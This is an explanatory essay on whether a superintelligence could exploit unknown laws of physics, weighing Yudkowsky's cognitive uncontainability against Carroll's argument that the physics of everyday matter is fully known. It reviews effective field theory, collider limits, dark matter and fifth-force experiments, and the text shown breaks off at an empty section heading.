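# Whether undiscovered physics could give a superintelligence unforeseeable capabilities

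## What does the claim say, and what would count as new physics?

A superintelligence is a hypothetical AI system far better than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task, including science and engineering. Some writers on AI risk think it could do things nobody today can foresee, because it might discover and use laws of nature that humans do not know. Some physicists reply that we already know all the laws that govern ordinary matter. If they are right, a superintelligence that builds things out of ordinary matter is limited to laws we already know, however much better it is at using them.

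The usual illustration of the first view is an air conditioner. Suppose you asked someone from the tenth century how people a thousand years later might cool their houses. They would understand the problem and might sensibly suggest building somewhere colder or leading a stream through the living room, but they would not think of an air conditioner. Even with the exact blueprint, they would have no reason to expect the machine to cool anything, because it relies on relations between pressure and temperature, and on the behaviour of electricity, that nobody then knew.

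Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known writers on AI risk, named what the air conditioner illustrates in *Cognitive uncontainability* (2015). He calls an agent cognitively uncontainable when we cannot hold all of its possible strategies in our own minds. ("Contain" here means to take in mentally, not to lock up.) A novice playing a strong chess program cannot take in all of its possible strategies on the board, but can still be sure that it will not knock over the pieces. A strongly uncontainable agent also knows facts that we lack, and it can use them in strategies that we would not expect to work even if someone showed them to us. The chess novice knows the rules and can follow a winning line once the program has played it, whereas the tenth-century reader of the blueprint would need a course in physics to understand why the design works.

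People who expect a superintelligence to be strongly uncontainable give two main reasons. The first is that some domains, such as human psychology, are so rich and so poorly understood that we should expect more surprises in them. The second is that people in the tenth century could not have anticipated the technology of the twentieth, even though both had the same kind of brain, so by induction we should doubt that ours is the first generation to know the true laws of the universe.

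Sceptics doubt the claim for two reasons. First, some domains look fully known. We understand chemistry well enough, for example, to say that no agent, however clever, will turn lead into gold with ordinary chemical reagents. Second, we see no trace of other civilisations, even though the universe is so large and old. This absence, known as the Fermi paradox, would be harder to explain if, say, faster-than-light travel were possible.

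Yudkowsky's definition requires only that the agent know facts we don't. It doesn't specify what kind of facts, and much of the disagreement depends on that.

### Laws, consequences and facts

A device can surprise a competent observer for at least three different reasons:

- It relies on a fundamental law that the observer does not know. A fundamental law is a rule for what the basic particles and forces are and how they behave.
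- It relies on a consequence of known laws that the observer has not worked out. Large numbers of particles often do things together that are very hard to foresee from the rules for each one.
- It relies on a fact about some particular system, such as what a lump of ore contains or how a certain brain is wired. No law fixes such facts, so someone has to go and look.

Physicists have long drawn similar distinctions. Victor Weisskopf separated "intensive" research, which looks for fundamental laws, from "extensive" research, which explains phenomena by known laws. Philip Anderson quotes him in *More is different* (1972) to argue against the idea that only intensive research is fundamental science. In *On the Concept of Law in Physics* (2014), Claus Kiefer similarly distinguishes fundamental laws, such as those of gravity and electromagnetism, from the emergent laws of complex systems, which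 follow from the fundamental ones in principle but have features that go well beyond them.

The distinction between laws and particular facts comes from Eugene Wigner's Nobel lecture, *Events, Laws of Nature, and Invariance Principles* (1963), which contrasts the laws of nature with "initial conditions", meaning everything about the world that the laws leave open. Wigner said that we know the laws with extraordinary precision and next to nothing about the initial conditions. The physicist James Hartle makes the same point in *Theories of Everything and Hawking's Wave Function of the Universe*, using a cat, a cannonball and an economics textbook. All three accelerate equally when dropped, which physicists have confirmed to a few parts in a trillion, but you can learn almost nothing about cats from that rule. Most of what is distinctive about a cat comes from chance events in four billion years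 of evolution, which Hartle calls "frozen accidents", a phrase he borrows from Murray Gell-Mann.

The boundaries are somewhat blurry. The boiling point of a fluid follows in principle from quantum mechanics, so it is a consequence of known laws, but an engineer who needs the number will usually look up a measurement. Two tests still settle most cases. If physicists would have to add a particle or force to their list, or change how one already on it behaves, to explain why the device works, the surprise is an unknown law. If they wouldn't, and someone with unlimited computing power could have predicted the effect from the laws and a full description of the parts, it is an unknown consequence. Anything missing from that description is an unknown fact.

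### Four cases

The air conditioner is an awkward example for the people who cite it. Its compressor squeezes a vapour, which heats up. The hot vapour releases heat outdoors and condenses. The liquid then passes through a narrow opening into a region of low pressure, where it boils at a low temperature and draws heat out of the room. All of this is the collective behaviour of enormous numbers of molecules. A designer can learn the relevant regularities by experimenting with gases and liquids, without knowing what a molecule is or why molecules attract one another. Nineteenth-century engineers built refrigerators on this cycle decades before quantum mechanics existed. Electricity involves a fundamental law, that of electromagnetism, but only to run the motor, and a water wheel could turn the compressor instead. So the tenth-century observer was mostly missing a consequence of fundamental laws,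 rather than a fundamental law. The observer had no way of telling which was missing, because nobody then had a list of fundamental laws to check.

A nuclear reactor is a better example of an unknown law, at least for an observer in 1900. Physicists then knew about gravity and electromagnetism but not about neutrons or nuclear forces, and a reactor needs both. A neutron splits a uranium nucleus, which releases energy and more neutrons, which split more nuclei. By 1938, when chemists in Berlin found that uranium splits, physicists had already discovered the neutron and knew that some strong force must hold nuclei together. Fission startled them, but it was largely a consequence of particles and forces they already knew about. Whether a reactor is an example of an unknown law or a surprising consequence of known physics therefore depends on what the observer already knows.

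Developing a new drug hardly ever raises questions about the laws of physics. A drug molecule sticks to a protein in the body through ordinary electrical attraction between atoms. The chemist doesn't know which protein matters in the disease, what shape it has, or what else in the body the molecule will stick to. Evolution settled those matters, and they are best thought of as Hartle's frozen accidents. Once the chemist knows the shapes, known laws determine whether the molecule binds, though the answer is often very hard to compute. Using only textbook physics, a superintelligence could produce a drug that surprised every pharmacologist.

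Faster-than-light travel is the opposite case. Kiefer explains that special relativity makes the speed of light the same for every observer in steady motion, and that all other physical laws must fit that structure. A cleverer arrangement of ordinary matter will not get around this, so if a superintelligence sent a signal faster than light, our list of laws would be wrong.

### Who relies on what

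The induction from past centuries appears to be about unknown laws, while the argument from rich domains like psychology is about consequences and facts. Writers on the risk side often use both without saying that they have switched from one to the other. The online AI safety explainer *What could a superintelligent AI do, and what would be physically impossible* does this. It first notes that Newton's theory of gravity was also supported by extensive observations until physicists found conditions where it failed, and suggests that an AI that found a similar discrepancy might do things we now believe impossible, such as communicating faster than light. It then adds that nanotechnology and Dyson spheres (structures around a star that capture its energy) are physically possible even if our present understanding of the limits is correct. This second point requires only known laws and far better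 engineering, so it would hold even if the first, which requires an unknown law, were false.

The physicists' reply is narrower than its slogans suggest. In a 2010 blog post, *The Laws Underlying The Physics of Everyday Life Are Completely Understood*, the theoretical physicist Sean Carroll argues that no unknown law is at work in everyday matter. He also lists things we do not understand, including high-temperature superconductivity (the loss of all electrical resistance in certain materials at temperatures where older theory did not predict it), the weather and how to cure cancer. He attributes these gaps to our poor grasp of the known laws' consequences, and describes that frontier of research as "jagged and unpredictable". When readers objected that science is full of unsolved problems, he replied in a second post, *Seriously, The Laws Underlying The Physics of Everyday Life Really Are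 Completely Understood*, that a person can know the rules of chess without being a grandmaster.

That comparison also helps the other side, because a superintelligence would be the grandmaster. If Carroll is right about the rules, it can't make a move that they forbid, but it can still beat us by a wide margin with moves we never considered.

People often object that even a superintelligence can't break the laws of physics. The online *Resources for Chapter 6* of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, lists this among the questions the book takes up. Put that way, the objection misses the more interesting version of the claim. An AI could use a law we haven't discovered without breaking any law of nature, just as the first nuclear reactor relied on some laws that physicists in 1900 had not found.

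In the second post, Carroll proposes that anyone claiming new physics is needed should be able to name one everyday phenomenon that cannot happen if general relativity and the Standard Model (the present theory of all known particles and of every force except gravity) are both correct. He says this would have been easy in 1900, because the physics of Newton and Maxwell could not explain why the Sun shines or why a table is solid. A room-temperature superconductor would not pass this test today, however much it changed the electricity grid, unless its behaviour conflicted with the known rules for electrons and nuclei. From here on, "new physics" means a new particle, a new force or a change in how the known ones behave.

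### Particles, fields and energy

Ordinary matter is made of a few kinds of particle. An atom is a nucleus of protons and neutrons with electrons around it. Protons and neutrons consist of quarks, and quarks and leptons (the family that includes the electron) are the smallest constituents of matter anyone has found. Carroll (2021) writes in *The Quantum Field Theory on Which the Everyday World Supervenes*, the technical version of his argument, that apart from nuclear reactions, everything around us is electrons plus about 254 kinds of stable nucleus.

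Physicists describe each kind of particle by a field, a quantity with a value at every point in space, like the temperature in a room. In quantum theory, the vibrations of a field come in whole units, and a particle is one of these units. A photon, the particle of light, is one unit of vibration in the electromagnetic field. Fields also account for forces. Two electrons repel each other through the electromagnetic field, and physicists calculate the repulsion by treating the electrons as if they exchanged photons.

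There are four known forces. The strong nuclear force holds quarks together and binds nuclei, and the weak nuclear force causes some kinds of radioactive decay. Neither has any direct effect much beyond the width of a nucleus, so only the other two, gravity and electromagnetism, act directly at larger scales. *Effective Field Theory for Spontaneously Broken Symmetry* (2024), a textbook, states that virtually every phenomenon we observe at large scales results either from gravity or from electromagnetism combined with quantum mechanics.

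Physicists sort situations by the energy each particle has when it meets another, because that energy determines whether the encounter can, for example, break a bond, disrupt a nucleus, or create a new particle. An object's total energy is a poor guide to what its particles can do. A ten-gram bullet travelling at a kilometre per second carries about two billion times the energy of a collision in the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), the most powerful particle accelerator yet built. But that energy is spread over so many particles that each proton has a hundredth of an electronvolt or less. An electronvolt (eV) is the energy one electron gains when it crosses a voltage of one volt.

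Most of the figures below come from Carroll's paper.

| Process | Energy in electronvolts |
|---|---|
| Motion of one proton in a speeding bullet | about 0.01 |
| Motion of one gas molecule at room temperature | about 0.04 |
| One photon of visible light | 1.7 to 3.3 |
| Chemical bond between two carbon atoms | 3.6 |
| Removing the electron from a hydrogen atom | 13.6 |
| Fusion of two heavy hydrogen nuclei (deuterium and tritium) | 18 million |
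| Splitting of one uranium nucleus | about 200 million |
| Carroll's generous upper limit for everyday life | 1 billion |
| Collisions between individual particles that physicists have explored thoroughly | 100 billion |
| Collision of two protons in the LHC | 13.6 trillion |

The last two rows differ because a proton is a bundle of smaller particles that share its energy, so any single encounter between these particles involves only part of the collision's total energy. The 13.6 trillion figure is from the collider's third run, as CERN Courier reports. That run ended on 29 June 2026, when CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory, switched the machine off for a long upgrade, according to the Dutch institute Nikhef in *CERN bids farewell to the LHC and enters Long Shutdown 3* (2026).

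The widest gap in the table is between chemistry and nuclear physics. A single fusion reaction releases about five million times the energy of a carbon bond. This gap is why the sceptics can be so confident that chemistry cannot turn lead into gold. A lead nucleus has 82 protons and a gold nucleus has 79, and it takes millions of electronvolts to knock protons out of a nucleus. Chemical reagents supply only a few electronvolts at a time and affect only the atom's outer electrons. A more intelligent chemist could not close a gap of that size by choosing better reagents. Particle accelerators do reach the necessary energies and can turn lead into gold, but in amounts far too small to see.

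## Why do physicists say the laws of everyday matter are known?

Physicists made this claim long before Carroll. In 1929 Paul Dirac, one of the founders of quantum mechanics, wrote that the laws behind all of chemistry were completely known, and that the only difficulty was that they led to equations too complicated to solve. Frank Wilczek (2015), in *Physics in 100 Years*, quotes Dirac and thinks the claim looks better than ever. Wilczek, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on the strong nuclear force, adds that physicists have tested the present equations much more precisely, and in much harsher conditions, than any chemist, biologist or engineer needs.

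Carroll's 2010 posts rely mainly on experiments. He writes that physicists can classify the particles and forces that might still exist and search for them, and that anything they have missed must be too heavy, too short-lived or too weak to affect what we see around us. In *One Last Stab* (2010), the third of these posts on his blog Preposterous Universe, he predicts that someone who asks a thousand years from now why a table is solid will get the same explanation in terms of electrons, protons and neutrons, even if physicists have found deeper layers by then. His 2021 paper goes further and explains why we should trust the known laws even in situations where nobody has tested them.

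### The argument in six steps

The claim covers what Carroll calls the everyday-life regime, which includes the energies, densities and temperatures that people encounter in ordinary life and the processes behind them, such as the nuclear reactions that produce sunlight. It does not cover the early universe, the surroundings of black holes and neutron stars, or dark matter, an unidentified substance that astronomers detect only through its gravity.

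Carroll argues as follows:

1. The laws underlying everyday life, whatever they are, very probably take the form of an effective field theory. This is a quantum theory of fields that is accurate below a stated energy, whatever deeper theory holds above it.
2. The Core Theory, which combines the Standard Model with general relativity for weak gravity, is a theory of this kind, and it agrees with every experiment so far in the everyday-life regime.
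3. Within this framework the Core Theory could be wrong in only two ways. The known fields might behave differently from how we think, or there might be more fields.
4. If the known fields behaved differently enough to matter in everyday life, this would grossly violate what physicists expect of effective field theories. Experiments also limit how large the differences can be.
5. Experiments show that any further fields are too heavy, too weakly coupled to ordinary matter or too rare to matter in everyday life.
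6. So we have good reason to believe that we know these laws completely.

He doesn't claim that physicists are close to a theory of everything. Particle physics is unfinished, as dark matter shows, and knowing how atoms behave does little to help anyone understand psychology or economics. He claims to have given good reasons for his view, not a proof, and he thinks science can never do more than that.

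The claim about further fields depends on laboratory searches. Most of the rest depends on how effective field theories work.

### Calculating without the deepest laws

Quantum calculations seem to require knowing what happens at extremely high energies, which nobody knows. To work out how two electrons repel each other, a physicist has to add up all the ways it could happen, including some in which short-lived intermediate particles carry enormous energies. In *TASI Lectures on Effective Field Theories*, Rothstein imagines an alien referee who rejects a proposal to test a human prediction about hydrogen because the calculation includes energies at which humans admit their physics breaks down. Other aliens fund the experiment anyway, and the prediction turns out to be right.

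In quantum theory, a particle with more momentum has a shorter wavelength, and as Adlam (2024) explains in *Quantum Field Theory and the Limits of Reductionism*, no probe can reveal anything smaller than its own wavelength. Low-energy particles therefore can't reveal fine detail. Physicists use this fact by choosing a cutoff, an energy above anything they want to study, and dividing every field into long-wavelength vibrations below the cutoff and short-wavelength ones above it.

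They then average over the short-wavelength vibrations. This leaves a theory of only the long-wavelength vibrations, with extra terms that account for the effects of the short-wavelength ones. These terms are local, meaning each describes fields interacting at a single point. The high-energy processes take place over a small region, but it is so small that it affects low-energy particles as if it were a point.

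The theory is useful despite its infinitely many extra terms because they are not all equally important, as their units show. In the units physicists use, every term must be an energy to the fourth power. A simple field, written φ, has units of energy, so a φ⁴ term needs only a plain number in front of it. A φ⁶ term has two powers of energy too many, so physicists divide it by Λ², the square of the cutoff. This gives (c/Λ²)φ⁶, where c is a plain number. In a process at energy E, the term's effect is roughly c × (E/Λ)², which is tiny if E is far below Λ. Terms with more fields come with higher powers of E/Λ.

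The alien referee was right that unknown high-energy physics has large effects. Rothstein points out that it contributes substantially to quantities like the electron's mass. But physicists get those quantities from measurements, which already include the unknown contributions. Only the small remaining terms could reveal the unknown physics.

A historical case shows this at work. In 1933 Enrico Fermi described beta decay, a kind of radioactivity in which a neutron turns into a proton, as four particles meeting at a point. Physicists later discovered that the particles actually exchange a heavy particle, the W boson, whose mass is equivalent to about 80 billion electronvolts. Bechtle, Chall and colleagues (2022), in *Bottoms Up*, write out the factor that describes the exchange:

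g² / (p² − m²) = −(g²/m²) × (1 + p²/m² + …)

Here g is the strength of the coupling, m is the mass of the W boson and p is the momentum that passes between the particles. The "1" in the last bracket gives Fermi's theory, in which the particles meet at a point, with a strength he could take from experiment. The next term is the leading correction. In beta decay p is around a million electronvolts, so the correction is less than one part in a billion. Fermi could therefore get the right answers without knowing that the W boson existed, and he had no chance of detecting it through this correction.

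### Weinberg's folk theorem

All this would be beside the point if the deepest laws of nature had nothing to do with quantum fields. Carroll's answer relies on an argument by Steven Weinberg, one of the architects of the Standard Model. Whatever the deepest theory is, it will look like a quantum field theory at low enough energies if four assumptions hold:

- Quantum mechanics is correct.
- The laws obey special relativity. Physicists call this Lorentz invariance.
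- Experiments far apart have unrelated results, unless someone has deliberately linked them beforehand. This is known as cluster decomposition.
- At low energies, the theory describes things that behave like particles.

Even if the deepest theory involves tiny strings, or a space made of separate points, ordinary matter would still behave as an effective field theory predicts.

In his 1996 talk *What is Quantum Field Theory, and What Did We Think It Is?*, Weinberg called this a "folk theorem" because nobody had proved it, and he admitted that he did not know how to state it in full generality. His reasoning treats fields as small disturbances of empty space, so it does not cover black holes. String theory is a counterexample to a stronger version, which says that any theory meeting the assumptions must be a quantum field theory at every energy. But string theory also looks like a field theory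 at low energies, and Weinberg knew of no counterexample to the low-energy version, which is the only one Carroll needs.

I think the conclusion is only about as secure as its assumptions. Physicists have tested quantum mechanics, Lorentz invariance and locality to great precision, but Carroll himself lists ways the argument could fail if one of them turned out to be only approximate.

The claim that these laws are known also assumes that an electron obeys the same equations in a rock as in a human heart, which Carroll calls the reductionist step in his second 2010 post. Adlam questions a related idea, that events at large scales always depend entirely on events at smaller ones. She argues that the mathematics connecting the two scales is more symmetric than physicists usually suppose, which leaves room for theories in which large-scale events help determine smaller ones. If such a theory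 were true, studying a few particles at a time might not reveal all the rules. She presents this as a possibility worth exploring and says her argument is not conclusive.

### The Core Theory in one equation

Wilczek proposed the name "Core Theory" partly because the word "model" suggests a temporary substitute for the real thing. Carroll fitted the whole theory on one slide for a talk in Oxford and published the slide in *The World of Everyday Experience, In One Equation* (2013) on Preposterous Universe.

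The equation gives the amplitude for the fields to go from one arrangement to another. An amplitude is a number whose squared size gives a probability. To find the amplitude, physicists add up contributions from every possible history between the two arrangements, and the equation's terms determine each one's contribution. The table lists the equation's parts in simplified notation, following Carroll's 2021 paper.

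| Part of the equation | What it does |
|---|---|
| R/16πG | Describes gravity as the curvature of space and time; G sets its strength |
| −¼F² | Describes the fields of the other three forces: electromagnetic, strong and weak |
| iψ̄γDψ | Describes how matter particles (quarks and leptons) move and respond to the forces |
| (DΦ)² − V(Φ) | Describes the Higgs field, which has a value other than zero even in empty space |
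| ψ̄YΦψ | Couples matter particles to the Higgs field, which gives particles such as the electron their mass |
| ΣO(Λ) | Adds the infinite series of further terms, which in general shrink with powers of the cutoff |
| k < Λ | Restricts the sum to vibrations below the cutoff |

Physicists have no complete quantum theory of gravity, but they have one that works at ordinary energies. *Gravitons and Pions* (2019) gives this as the reason general relativity belongs in the Core Theory. This quantum theory applies only where gravity is weak, which includes planets and falling apples but excludes black holes, the very early universe and perhaps neutron stars.

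Most of the equation matters little under everyday conditions. At low temperatures the heavy particles decay, which leaves protons, neutrons, electrons, photons, neutrinos and gravitons (the presumed particles of gravity). Single neutrinos and gravitons hardly affect anything. The rest make up atoms and light, and the electrical forces left over between atoms hold molecules together, which accounts for all of chemistry.

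### How large could the corrections be?

The equation includes an infinite series of terms that nobody has written out. To judge whether they could contain a useful surprise, Carroll estimates their size. He puts the cutoff at 100 billion (10¹¹) electronvolts, the limit of what physicists have thoroughly explored. A typical leading correction has a relative size of (E/Λ)², where E is the energy of the process and Λ is the cutoff.

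For chemistry, at an energy of 10 electronvolts, the ratio of the energy to the cutoff is 10⁻¹⁰. Squaring that gives a correction of 10⁻²⁰, or one part in a hundred billion billion. Even the best atomic clocks are not accurate enough to detect a change that small. For the fusion of deuterium and tritium, at 18 million electronvolts, the correction is about 3 parts in 100 million. At a billion electronvolts, the upper edge of the everyday-life regime, it reaches one part in ten thousand.

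One possible term scales with E/Λ instead of (E/Λ)², but it affects only neutrinos. Weinberg (2021), in *On the Development of Effective Field Theory*, thinks physicists have already seen its effect, because it would give neutrinos the tiny masses that experiments have found.

These estimates assume that the plain number c in front of each correction is of order one, neither huge nor tiny. Carroll calls this a "natural" expectation and notes that it holds where physicists know the complete theory and can calculate the numbers. In Fermi's case, for instance, the number in front of p²/m² is exactly 1.

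This assumption matters much more at higher energies. To change a chemical energy by one per cent, c would have to be about 10¹⁸, and I know of no reason to expect a value that large. At a billion electronvolts, a value of 100 would be enough. The estimate is therefore extremely safe for chemistry and materials, but much less safe for the most energetic processes that Carroll counts as everyday.

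The expectation has also failed before. Weinberg points to the energy of empty space and the mass of the Higgs boson, which are both far smaller than this sort of reasoning suggests, and nobody knows why. These failures are a good reason to prefer measurements to expectations. They are not evidence that the suppressed corrections are large, because both concern terms that a high cutoff should make larger, and both numbers came out too small.

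*The Higgs boson through the lens of electroweak precision data* (Fischer, Haller and colleagues, 2026) compares precise data on the W boson, the Z boson (another carrier of the weak force) and related quantities with the Standard Model's predictions, and calculates how large each of 32 possible leading corrections could be without spoiling the agreement. Experiments of this kind limit the combination c/Λ², so nobody has to guess c separately. With energy measured in trillions of electronvolts, Carroll's choice of c = 1 and a cutoff Λ of 10¹¹ electronvolts makes this combination equal to 100. The 32 limits range from about 52 down to less than 0.005, so every correction must be smaller than Carroll assumed, and the most tightly constrained must be smaller by a factor of about 20,000.

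Setting c to 1 turns the tight limits into minimum values for Λ. Fischer and colleagues find minimums of 10 to 15 trillion electronvolts for the best-constrained terms, which would reduce the correction in chemistry to about 10⁻²⁴. A review, *Global fits and the search for new physics* (2025), reports similar figures from a fit of 36 terms, and limits as high as 200 trillion electronvolts from some other studies.

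However, Fischer and colleagues varied only one correction at a time. If all 32 vary together, the data they used limit only ten combinations of them, and large corrections could in principle go undetected by cancelling one another. de Blas, Goncalves and colleagues (2025), in *Constraining new physics effective interactions via a global fit*, addressed this by adding data on the Higgs boson, the top quark and rare particle decays, and letting all their terms vary at once. The limits became looser, especially when they allowed the heaviest family of quarks and leptons to behave differently from the other two. Such cancellations are hard to exclude completely, but they would have to be enormous to affect chemistry.

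One measurement of the W boson's mass, from the CDF experiment in the United States, differs from the other results by almost four standard deviations, and Fischer and colleagues left it out of their fit. If CDF is right, the Standard Model probably needs an addition. But the discrepancy is less than a tenth of one per cent of the W boson's mass, and the W boson plays no direct part in chemistry.

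I think a more interesting objection is that a very weak effect can still matter if it makes something possible that no stronger force allows. The weak force would appear as one of these small corrections in the equations of a physicist who knew only the other forces. Yet the Sun could not shine without it, because hydrogen fusion begins with a proton turning into a neutron, and no other known force can cause that. A new correction could matter in the same way if it allowed a process that the known forces forbid.

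Weinberg expected such processes to exist. The best-known candidate is proton decay. The main terms of the Core Theory rule it out almost entirely, though apparently by accident rather than because of any deep principle. Wilczek also predicts that physicists will see it one day, but he describes the searches so far as heroic and unsuccessful. If protons do decay, they do so too rarely to affect ordinary matter.

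### Why Newton's law was different

Carroll argues that the Core Theory is safer than Newton's law of gravity, which was enormously successful but still turned out to be an approximation. His reason is that Newton's formula doesn't indicate where it stops working. It makes the force between two masses proportional to each mass and to one over the square of the distance, and it gives an answer for any values you put in. It fails when gravity is strong, as astronomers could tell from small discrepancies in the orbit of Mercury. Before they had such evidence, it could just as well have failed where gravity is very weak, at high speeds, or for antimatter, and they could only find out by testing each situation separately.

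Whether an effective field theory applies depends on the energy with which particles meet, measured in the frame where their total momentum is zero. If the theory works up to some energy, and the assumptions behind it hold, it should also work in every arrangement of matter that stays below that energy, including arrangements nobody has tried, such as a new molecule or a machine that no human could have designed. A superintelligence could arrange atoms in ways we have never imagined, but each electron would still meet its neighbours at energies of a few electronvolts.

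Physicists can sometimes also calculate the energy at which an effective theory must fail. In Fermi's theory, the probability of certain collisions grows with energy until it passes 100 per cent, which is impossible. Bechtle and colleagues put the breakdown at about 300 billion electronvolts, while *Gedanken Worlds without Higgs* (2009) uses a more lenient criterion and puts it at 620 billion. The W boson appeared at 80 billion. Such a calculation therefore gives the highest energy at which something new can first appear, though it may appear at a much lower one. This is why Carroll bases his cutoff on the energies that experiments have explored.

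The estimate of tiny corrections is also limited to unknown particles that are too heavy for low-energy collisions to produce. A light particle would need its own field in the equation, and averaging over high energies would not reveal that this field was missing. Physicists can rule out such a particle only by searching for it.

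## Could an unknown particle or force have gone unnoticed?

According to Carroll, an undiscovered field could affect everyday life in three ways. It could change how known particles interact, but experiments have already limited the size of such changes. It could supply a new long-lived particle that drifts through ordinary matter and affects it. Carroll's example is a particle that takes part in the brain chemistry of conscious creatures, an idea he credits to a Philip Pullman novel. Or the field's particles could be so light and interact so weakly that nobody would ever detect a single one, while large numbers of them together produced a force, as happens with gravity. Physicists call a new force of this kind a fifth force. They look for new particles mainly with colliders and underground detectors, and for new forces with very sensitive balances.

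### Making the particle in a collider

Suppose an unknown particle, X, affects electrons. An electron and an X approach each other, exchange a carrier particle, Y, and move apart. Physicists draw this as a diagram, and quantum field theory lets them rotate it by ninety degrees. Some of the particles then run backwards in time, which is mathematically the same as their antiparticles running forwards. The rotated diagram shows an electron and a positron (the electron's antiparticle) annihilating into a Y, which turns into an X and an anti-X.

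This relation is called crossing symmetry. The same couplings appear in both processes, so if X can scatter off electrons, electron-positron collisions can create it, as long as they have enough energy to make two X particles. The same reasoning applies to quarks.

X must be electrically neutral and unaffected by the strong force, or physicists would have seen it long ago. It would leave no track in a detector, but physicists can still detect it indirectly. The best-known example comes from the Large Electron-Positron Collider (LEP), which ran at CERN from 1989 to 2000 and produced Z bosons in large numbers. A Z boson decays almost at once, sometimes into particles that detectors can register and sometimes into neutrinos, which they can't. Each additional kind of invisible decay shortens the Z's life and reduces the share of decays into visible particles, so physicists can work out how many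 kinds of light neutrino the Z decays into by measuring how often it produces quarks. The Core Theory has three kinds, and the four LEP experiments together found 2.9840 ± 0.0082.

Carroll uses this number, which is two standard deviations below three, but physicists have since corrected it. The experimenters needed the number of collisions to turn a count of quark events into a rate, and they worked it out from electrons and positrons that glanced off each other at small angles. *Beam-beam effects on the luminosity measurement at LEP* (2019) showed that the densely charged bunches of particles had biased this measurement. Janot and Jadach (2019), in *Improved Bhabha cross section at LEP*, then recalculated how often the glancing collisions should happen. The two corrections bring Carroll's number to 2.9963 ± 0.0074, which removes the twenty-year-old discrepancy.

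A fourth light neutrino would have raised the count to four, more than 130 standard deviations from the measured value. Carroll concludes that no unknown particle lighter than half the Z's mass, or about 45 billion electronvolts, interacts with ordinary matter as strongly as neutrinos do. That conclusion goes slightly further than the measurement, which covers only particles that the Z decays into. A particle that interacts only through its own force carrier could leave the Z's decays almost unchanged. Physicists search for such particles by looking for collisions in which a single photon or jet of particles flies off with nothing visible on the other side to balance its momentum.

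The argument from crossing symmetry is also weaker when the carrier is very light. The strength of the exchange is roughly g²/m² if the energy E is far below the carrier's mass m, and roughly g²/E² if it is far above. With a light carrier, X could therefore scatter off slow electrons fairly often, while a collider working at 100 billion electronvolts would hardly ever produce an X. Carroll replies that the carrier itself would then show up in the LEP count. That is true only if the Z decays into it often enough. Light, weakly coupled fields need other tests, such as looking for the force directly or checking whether stars lose heat faster than expected, because such particles would carry energy out of a star's core.

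### Particles that are already around us

A particle heavier than about 100 billion electronvolts might be beyond the reach of present colliders, but it could still be all around us, left over from the early universe. There can't be many of them, because if stable particles like this together outweighed dark matter, astronomers would have noticed their gravity. Carroll calculates that the Solar System can contain at most about 3 × 10¹¹/m of them per litre, where m is the particle's mass in electronvolts. At 100 billion electronvolts that is three per litre, compared with more than 10²² molecules in a litre of air.

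Dark matter particles should move at hundreds of kilometres per second, so even at three per litre, hundreds of millions could pass through a human body every second. Their effect depends on how often they hit something, and neutrinos show that a large flow of particles can do very little. Carroll estimates that around ten trillion neutrinos pass through each square centimetre near Earth every second, but that only about one interacts with a person's body in a lifetime.

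His estimate of one is probably too low. Zhu (2026), in *First Measurement of Solar Neutrinos through Elastic Neutrino-Electron Scattering*, reports that XENONnT, a detector filled with liquid xenon, has detected low-energy neutrinos from the Sun hitting electrons. The measured flow is about 10¹¹ neutrinos per square centimetre per second. The measurement required 2.46 tonne-years of data, which is the mass of xenon multiplied by the observation time. A 70-kilogram person who lives for 80 years amounts to 5.6 tonne-years. At the usual interaction rate, solar neutrinos should hit that person's electrons a few thousand times in a lifetime, or about once a week.

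The correction doesn't change Carroll's conclusion. Potassium in the same body undergoes about 4,000 radioactive decays every second, and a typical decay releases more energy than one of these knocks. A new particle would have to interact billions of times more often than neutrinos to match the radioactivity people are already exposed to. A detector like XENONnT, which is built to register single knocks, would almost certainly detect it.

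### How to look for a fifth force

The lighter a force's carrier is, the farther the force reaches. If the carrier has a mass of m electronvolts, the range is about 2 × 10⁻⁵/m centimetres, so a carrier of 0.2 electronvolts gives a range of one micrometre, a thousandth of a millimetre. To search for such a force, physicists usually write the energy between two masses a distance r apart as

V(r) = −(Gm₁m₂/r) × (1 + α e^(−r/λ))

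The part before the bracket is ordinary Newtonian gravity. In the second term, α is the new force's strength compared with gravity, and λ is its range. An experiment that finds no deviation from Newton sets an upper limit on α for each value of λ.

The best instrument for detecting forces with ranges from about a micrometre to a metre is the torsion balance, which Henry Cavendish used in 1798 to measure gravity between objects in a laboratory. A small weight hangs from a thin wire, and the experimenter moves another mass close to it. Even a tiny sideways pull on the weight twists the wire, while the Earth's gravity doesn't because it pulls straight down.

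*Short-Range Tests of the Gravitational Inverse-Square Law* (Murata, Fujiie and Suzuki, 2026) describes the modern versions. A group at the University of Washington hung a platinum disc 54 micrometres thick from an 83-centimetre wire and rotated a second platinum disc close to it. Both discs have patterns that repeat 18 and 120 times around the circle, so any attraction between them twists the wire back and forth 18 and 120 times per turn, frequencies the researchers can pick out from the noise. A thin metal membrane between the discs blocks electric forces. The researchers brought the discs to within 52 micrometres of each other and compared the twist with Newton's prediction.

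The limits get so much worse at short range because of the exponential in the formula. At a distance of 52 micrometres, a force with a range of 10 micrometres has faded by a factor of about 180. One with a range of one micrometre has faded by a factor of about 4 × 10²², so this balance could never detect it. Experimenters have to bring the surfaces closer together, but then there is no room for a shield, and the Casimir force, an attraction between uncharged surfaces that comes from quantum effects in the electromagnetic field, interferes with the measurement. Researchers in Indiana got around this by covering patches of gold and silicon with the same thin layer of gold. The Casimir force depends mostly on the surface, so it is nearly the same over both materials, whereas a force that acts on mass would be stronger over the denser gold.

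The centimetre figure in the table comes from Murata and colleagues, and the others come from Carroll, who used data collected in 2009.

| Range of the new force | Greatest strength still allowed |
|---|---|
| 1 centimetre | less than a ten-thousandth of gravity |
| 1 millimetre | about a thousandth of gravity |
| 0.1 millimetre | weaker than gravity |
| 1 micrometre | about 10⁹ times gravity, or 10⁻²⁷ of electromagnetism |
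| 10⁻¹⁰ metres, about the width of an atom | about 10⁻⁶ of electromagnetism |

Some of these limits are now tighter. The Washington group's experiment, published in 2020, rules out a new force as strong as gravity at any range above about 39 micrometres. The Indiana group has improved its limit near a tenth of a micrometre about a thousandfold. Its measurements also cover one micrometre, so Carroll's figure for that distance is probably too generous. Progress between these distances is slow. *Microscale torsion resonators for short-range gravity experiments* (2024) notes that below 100 micrometres only centimetre-sized balances have been sensitive enough to detect a force as weak as gravity, and proposes much smaller devices for this range.

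### Could a hidden force be useful?

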